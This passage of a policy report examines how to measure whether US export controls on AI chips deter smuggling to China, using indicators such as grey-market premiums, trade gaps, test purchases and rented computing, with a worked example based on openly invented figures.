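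The release of a new closed model can help separate these explanations. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A release suddenly widens the gap between closed and open models, which makes copying more valuable, while the chance of getting caught may stay much the same. Attempts should therefore jump after a release if they had fallen only because open models were good enough, but rise only a little if developers had stopped because they feared the consequences.

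An analyst would need to compare releases with similar leads over the best open model at the time. Suppose one release with a ten-point lead on a programming test attracted 5 million attempted extractions in its first month, and a later one with the same lead attracted 1 million. That would be fairly good evidence that the controls had discouraged copying, provided the company hadn't become worse at detecting attempts. If the later model led by only two points, the same drop would be almost no evidence of deterrence.

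## Which indicators to read together

BIS already has a framework for judging whether its controls work, and it includes the right question about smuggling. Coyne presents it as the bureau's response to the Evidence Act, a 2018 law that requires federal agencies to list the policy questions they want to answer, the data and methods they would use, and the obstacles they expect. Once a control is in force, BIS staff ask whether it ended legal trade with the restricted country and how much it restricted shipments through third countries. They also ask, "To what extent did it limit black market trade or smuggling?"

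The evidence in Coyne's slides doesn't answer that question. BIS's listed sources include its own licensing and enforcement statistics, shipment records, industry surveys, trade databases, think-tank reports and news articles. For AI chips, the slides contain charts of trade by customs code, marked with the dates of the controls, and a few press reports about smuggling. The slides include no comparison product or country. BIS would also learn little from the listed sources about what share of smuggling it detects, what smuggled chips cost or how much computing power Chinese companies rent. Coyne doesn't say what result would lead BIS to revise a control, so officials could decide that after seeing the figures.

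Licensing statistics can overstate legal exports. Matt Borman, a former senior BIS official, says that companies use only about half of the export licences they get, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official*. An analyst who estimated smuggling by subtracting licensed chips from the chips in China would therefore underestimate it. Borman thinks the most useful new data would cover sensitive goods leaving third countries.

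### What Congress, auditors and researchers have asked for

Few of the many people who have asked whether the chip controls work have asked for a measure of smuggling. Senators asked GAO to report by December 2024 on the effectiveness of the October 2022 rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Senators Request GAO Report on Effectiveness of Export Controls on Semiconductors*. The report GAO published that month gives useful information about how officials ran the policy, describing how BIS wrote the rules, worked with six other agencies and answered companies' questions.

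*The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, asks for more money for BIS, larger fines and outside reviews of chip makers' compliance plans. These are all inputs, but the staff used an outcome to conclude that the controls were failing, because investigators kept finding American chips in Russian weapons. That evidence doesn't depend on how many cases BIS brings. AI servers don't turn up on battlefields, so the closest equivalent is a search of Chinese purchasing records like the one C4ADS made.

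The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged Congress to give BIS another $215 million. ARI wrote that the controls have produced "meaningful results" and cited prosecutions over billions of dollars' worth of smuggled chips as a reason for more enforcement. BIS treats a rise in cases as a sign of deterrence, while ARI treats cases as a sign of how much smuggling remains.

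Three proposals would produce better data. CSIS's *From Reaction to Strategy* recommends that exporters use approved logistics firms, which would have to tell BIS when a consignment doesn't arrive on time. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General recommends that BIS test whether it is checking the right exports and work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. BIS accepted the Inspector General's first recommendation and rejected the second.

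The most ambitious request is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Representatives Stanton and Issa introduced in April. It would give the State Department's intelligence bureau 360 days to report on every chip control aimed at China and assess whether each one works, using quantitative evidence where practicable. The report would cover China's ability to acquire advanced chips, but the bill doesn't specify how to measure smuggling, so the bureau would have to choose a measure.

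### Seven indicators

The table shows how seven indicators should move in three situations. In the "hide better" column, smugglers move as many chips as before but are harder to catch.

| Indicator | If deterrence works | If smuggling grows | If smugglers only hide better | How soon it responds | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case counts | Up or down | Up | Down | Years | BIS and the Justice Department |
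| Estimated volume | Down, unless detection improves | Up | Down | One to two years | Research groups, using court records and news reports |
| Grey-market premium | Up if sellers are afraid, down if buyers are | Up if demand grew, down if supply got easier | Little change | Days or weeks | Traders in China |
| Trade gap | Down | Up | Up or down, depending on which customs service they deceive | A few months | Customs services |
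| Random-check failure rate | Down | Up | Down | About a year | Nobody yet, but BIS could collect it |
| Test purchases (share of orders refused) | Up | No clear change | No change | Weeks | Nobody yet, but BIS could collect it |
| Rented computing | Up if buyers rent instead | No clear change | No change | A month or two | Data centres and cloud companies |

Governments are most likely to confuse deterrence with better hiding, because both can lower the estimated volume and the random-check failure rate. Test purchases distinguish the two, because a distributor's answer to an undercover buyer doesn't depend on how well other people hide their servers. A second, more thorough team of inspectors would also help. The premium offers a clue, though a weaker one, because better hiding doesn't make chips scarcer.

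Case counts change so slowly that they are almost useless for judging a new rule. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case. At that pace, a case that BIS opens in 2027 under the November 2026 rule would close in 2031 or 2032. During the period the auditors examined, BIS had opened 290 cases about exports to Russia and Belarus and closed seven. That was too few to show whether BIS followed its own enforcement policies, so the auditors dropped that part of their work. Indictments also lag, but by less.

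### A worked example, one year after the November rule

Suppose an analyst looks back in November 2027. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | Year to November 2026 | Year to November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip cases | 12 | 20 |
| BIS agents working on AI chips | 30 | 50 |
| Grey-market premium for a B300 server | 400% | 520% |
| Malaysian trade gap, servers a month | 1,000 | 500 |
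| Computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad | 1,000,000 H100e | 1,300,000 H100e |

An official could describe the first four rows as a success, with more cases, a higher price for smugglers' goods and half as much missing trade. At least six explanations are worth testing against the figures:

| Explanation | Cases up | Premium up | Malaysian gap down | Renting up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
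| Brokers are more afraid of punishment | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits if buyers rent instead |
| Brokers can't get servers to divert | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits if buyers rent instead |
| Smugglers moved to other countries | Fits | Fits if the new routes cost more | Fits | No bearing |
| Smugglers mislabel servers in China | Fits | Weak fit | Fits | No bearing |
| Smuggling became easier and grew | Fits | Doesn't fit | Fits only if smugglers also moved or hid | No bearing |
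| Chinese buyers wanted fewer smuggled chips | Fits | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits if they preferred renting |

The rise in cases does not show whether violations became more or less common. There were 0.4 cases per agent in both years, so the extra staff could explain the whole increase. In its budget request for fiscal 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security itself told Congress that with many more agents "large penalties will become more frequent".

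The higher premium is strong evidence against the last two explanations, since both should have lowered it. The smaller Malaysian gap suggests that smuggling through Malaysia did not grow, unless smugglers also changed their paperwork. That leaves the first four explanations.

Customs data can test two of these explanations, mislabelling and rerouting. Suppose China's imports of computer parts from Malaysia didn't change. That would make mislabelling less likely. But if the trade gap on other routes, such as Vietnam and Hong Kong, rose from 400 servers a month to 700, three-fifths of the fall in Malaysia would have moved to those routes.

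Renting also matters, because the November rule is mainly about access to computing power. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the rule, says its aim is to stop companies from getting round the controls by using data centres in third countries. Suppose other customers of the same data centres increased their use by 20%. Chinese companies would have rented 1.2 million H100e if they had grown at that rate, so they rented 100,000 more than expected. If each smuggled server holds eight B200s, or about 20 H100e, the analyst can add everything up:

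| Change over the year | H100e |
|---|---|
| 500 fewer servers a month through Malaysia | −120,000 |
| 300 more servers a month on other routes | +72,000 |
| Renting beyond the growth of other customers | +100,000 |
| Total | +52,000 |

In this example, smuggling fell by 48,000 H100e, and fear of punishment may have caused the drop. But Chinese companies still ended the year with more American computing power than the analyst would have expected. The control would have deterred some smugglers without achieving its purpose.

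The total could easily be wrong. Chinese AI companies may have been growing faster than other customers for reasons unrelated to smuggling, in which case some of the 100,000 isn't displacement. The rule also requires data centres to find out who owns their customers, so some Chinese renters who appear new may have already been renting under another name. BIS may also have licensed some of the renting.

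Fear and scarcity are still hard to tell apart, since both raise the premium and shrink the gap. Suppose BIS placed 100 test orders in each of two years, and distributors refused 25 in the first year and 45 in the second. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a rise that large. The undercover buyers would have to record the reason for each refusal, because some distributors may refuse only because they have sold out. Refusals because of the export rules, from distributors that had servers to sell, would be the best evidence of deterrence in this example.

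### How much a second indicator adds

Most readings make an explanation more or less likely without ruling it out. A likelihood ratio expresses how much. It is the chance of seeing the reading if the explanation is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the explanation is false. An analyst can then update the odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose that before looking at any data the analyst gives a 25% chance that deterrence noticeably reduced smuggling, which is odds of 1 to 3, or 0.33. These probabilities are also invented:

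| Reading | If deterrence reduced smuggling | If it didn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The premium rises | 75% | 50% | 1.5 |
| The Malaysian gap halves | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| The Malaysian gap halves, when the premium is known to have risen | 65% | 50% | 1.3 |

The higher premium raises the odds to 0.5, a probability of 33%. If the gap were independent of the premium, the smaller gap would double the odds to 1, or 50%. But they probably aren't independent. If Nvidia ships fewer servers to Southeast Asia, the premium rises because chips are scarcer in China, and the gap shrinks because Malaysian brokers have less to divert, even if nobody is more afraid of prison. So once the analyst knows that the premium rose, a smaller gap is more likely even without deterrence. It should therefore multiply the odds by only 1.3, to 0.65, or 39%.

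The second indicator therefore adds six percentage points instead of 17. A single cut in Nvidia's shipments could make an analyst almost certain that the controls deter violations if the analyst treated five such indicators as independent.

Test purchases would add more evidence, because a shortage doesn't make distributors refuse orders over export rules. Suppose the rise in refusals is four times as likely if deterrence worked as if it didn't, even after accounting for the other two readings. The odds that deterrence worked would then be 2.6 to 1, a probability of 72%. A rise in the number of cases from 12 to 20 would add nothing if it were equally likely whether or not deterrence worked.

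These ratios are judgements, and the result depends heavily on the starting probability. With the same three readings, a sceptic who starts at 10% ends at 46%, while an optimist who starts at 50% ends at 89%. Writing the numbers down still helps two analysts see whether they disagree about the data or only about the starting probability.

### Rules for designing the evaluation

The analyst should choose the indicators and comparison countries before a rule takes effect. If each of seven independent indicators has a 20% chance of moving in the hoped-for direction by luck, there is a 79% chance that at least one will, so a press office that chooses afterwards can usually find a favorable result to announce. Writing down the likelihood ratios in advance would also help, since it is tempting to decide that a reading was informative after seeing which way it went.

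It is too late to do this fully for the November rule, but BIS is taking public comments on it until 19 January, according to Morrison Foerster. Researchers could use that period to ask for rental records in a common format. BIS should also specify how data centres report sites that share work over a network, since the rule counts linked sites together.

BIS should publish denominators, such as the number of exports it checks, with its counts of violations. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, BIS selected 62 exports to China and Hong Kong for checks after shipment in fiscal 2022, or about one in 33,000, and 238 in fiscal 2023, or about one in 8,000. A fourfold rise in violations found would therefore not have been surprising, even if buyers' behavior had not changed.

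BIS told the auditors that comparing its checks with all exports is misleading, because most exports are outside its authority and many of the others, such as farm goods, pose little risk. This objection is reasonable, but BIS could settle the dispute over the right denominator by publishing the number of exports that need a BIS licence and the number of sites that should hold controlled AI chips.

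BIS also cited the fact that almost 20% of Russia-related checks didn't end favourably as proof that checks are effective, but officers couldn't complete most of that 20%. If checks also deterred buyers, the rate should eventually fall, and by BIS's reasoning the programme would then look less effective.

AI chips need separate figures because a total that combines them with other goods is little help in tracking them. The 2025 enforcement record, for example, also includes firearms and helicopter parts. BIS could attach the relevant control number to every case, check, seizure and licence, then publish separate totals for advanced chips and the servers that contain them. Totals in computing power would be much more useful than totals in dollars, because prices change quickly.

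The people who measure smuggling shouldn't depend on the result for their budget or promotion. Otherwise the measure can become distorted, as Campbell's law predicts and clearance rates show. BIS made the same argument when it refused to set a number of high-risk checks, saying that staff might rush them to "meet a metric". The auditors replied that BIS already sets targets for checks in its annual performance plan. The solution is probably to have an outside body choose the random sample and set its size on statistical grounds, and to judge inspectors on how thorough they are.

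The State Department's intelligence bureau, which the House bill proposes for the job, would be more independent than BIS but would still need its data. GAO would be another reasonable choice. BIS itself has a poor record. In 2020 auditors found that its staff chose exports for checks inconsistently. BIS agreed to write procedures, but the 2026 audit found that the resulting guides explained only how to enter data.

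The distributors chosen for test orders and the sites chosen for random visits have to stay secret until the work is finished, like the customs codes in a trade-gap test. The government can still announce that it uses these methods, which might deter some people.

### What the measurements would cost

Secrecy makes the results harder to verify. The inspector general's audit of checks in China lists 23 that BIS never carried out, on goods worth $1.75 million, but BIS had the product categories removed from the public version. Readers can see that four of the checks involved $467,308 of one type of product, but not whether it was chips. The House bill would allow a classified annex, which could have the same effect. As a compromise, GAO or congressional staff could review the full data and publicly confirm that the published totals are right.

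Random checks would take up officers' time. BIS had 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad during the period the Russia audit covered. If those 12 people had also carried out the 430 random checks needed to detect a fall in diversion from 10% to 5%, each would have had about 36 extra visits a year. With the 65 officers BIS wants, each would have fewer than seven.

Test purchases could be expensive without careful planning. In the example, distributors accepted 75 of the first 100 orders. Paying for one $550,000 server per accepted order would cost about $41 million, nearly half of what BIS's enforcement arm received in fiscal 2025. Undercover buyers would therefore have to cancel before payment, which might make distributors suspicious of new customers. Honest new companies could then find it harder to buy servers.

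Companies would have to do much of the work of measuring rented computing. Morrison Foerster already advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese-owned customers. A proper comparison would also need usage records for other customers, who have done nothing to attract suspicion. Some of them would object to a foreign government seeing how much computing they buy. Data centres could ease this concern by reporting only totals for each group and having an auditor check a sample of the records.

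Random visits also require foreign governments to cooperate. The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule after protests from industry and partner countries, and the visits could cause similar resentment. BIS told the auditors that the number of checks it makes depends partly on whether its officers can get access. Measuring the trade gap requires no such permission because customs services already publish the figures, so it is the easiest of the seven indicators for an outside researcher to start with.
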